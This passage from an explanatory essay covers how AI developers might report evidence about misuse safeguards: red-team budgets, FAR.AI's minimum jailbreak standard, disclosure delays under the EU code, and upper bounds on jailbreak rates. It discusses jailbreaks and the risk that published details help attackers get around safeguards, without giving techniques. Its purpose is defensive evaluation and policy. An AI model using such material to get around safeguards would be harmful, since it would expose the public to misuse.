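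The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards* sets out five steps, which Clymer and colleagues, three of whom work at the institute, used to structure their example. A developer first states which attackers and harms the safeguards must deal with, then describes the safeguards, collects evidence about them, and continues to assess them after release, when many more people can attack them. Finally, the developer argues that all this is sufficient. These steps fit the attack claim closely, but they concern misuse, so a developer would still have to write the ordinary-use claim separately.

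FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard, sets a pass mark instead of a reporting format. It lists popular jailbreak techniques, and methods for combining them, that any leading model should withstand. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that other developers already use defences against all of them. Failing is therefore strong evidence of poor safeguards, but passing doesn't certify that a model is secure. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also sees the test, which leaves out adaptive attacks, as a minimum for any deployed model. If a model passes, its developer can claim that it resists attacks made with a small budget, and should state that budget.

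### Would the details help attackers?

Some published safety claims would help attackers. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that making hidden safeguards visible had made them easier to get around, and criminals can use a published list of what it takes to break each model to choose which one to try first. But a claim about an attack needs to state only the hours, money and access it took, and the result. It can leave out the prompts and how the classifiers work.

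Delaying publication can reduce the remaining risk by giving the developer time to fix the problem. Under the EU code, a developer can normally delay an independent tester's publication by no more than 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. The AI Office receives the full report, with only the redactions that national security law requires, so a regulator can check details that the public doesn't see.

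Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that confidentiality agreements keep researchers from publishing jailbreaks, and that companies have an incentive to play down how serious jailbreaks are. The attack claim should therefore state whether the testers were free to publish. If they needed the developer's permission, readers should give less weight to a report that they found nothing.

### Can anyone compare the budgets?

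Ten hours of an expert's time, $500 in fees and 400 automated calls can't be compared precisely, because there is no fixed rate for converting one into another. The UK AI Security Institute could report a 40-fold difference between two models because it measured expert effort on both.

Developers can have each red team also attack a reference system that other teams have tested. If one team breaks the reference system in two hours and another takes 20, readers know that 100 hours of the first team's work probably test a system more thoroughly than 100 hours of the second's. The developer should also report the red team's budget in every unit it recorded, since hours matter most for a skilled volunteer and fees matter most for someone running an automated attack.

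Shared severity scales would help compare how bad jailbreaks are, rather than how much work they took. Anthropic has asked for comments on its draft scale, and OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### Do careful developers pay the most?

Requirements to report test results may discourage thorough testing, because it costs money and finds embarrassing flaws. If one developer pays for 1,000 hours of attacks and reports two universal jailbreaks, while another pays for ten hours and reports none, the second would look safer in a headline.

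Stating the upper limit on the true rate as well as the count corrects this. With two breaks in 1,000 hours, the true rate is probably below one per 160 hours. With none in ten hours, it could be as high as about one every three hours. The first developer can therefore make the stronger claim, even though it found more breaks.

Others can also bear part of the cost. FAR.AI tested four companies' models from outside under the same conditions, and suggests that governments could require the products they buy to meet its minimum standard. Developers that had skimped on safeguards would then lose sales. The EU code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail. This is reasonable for paperwork, but a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large company's if it is equally capable.

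### What if readers want one number?

Safety claims can give a separate figure for each question. A school choosing a homework assistant can start from the ordinary-use rate. If its pupils send 500,000 requests a year and use the hypothetical app much as other people do, it should expect about three harmful answers a year. A government official worried about chemical weapons should look at the 130 hours that skilled attackers needed to find a method that worked on 7 of the 20 weapons. Neither the school nor the official could use an average of the two figures.
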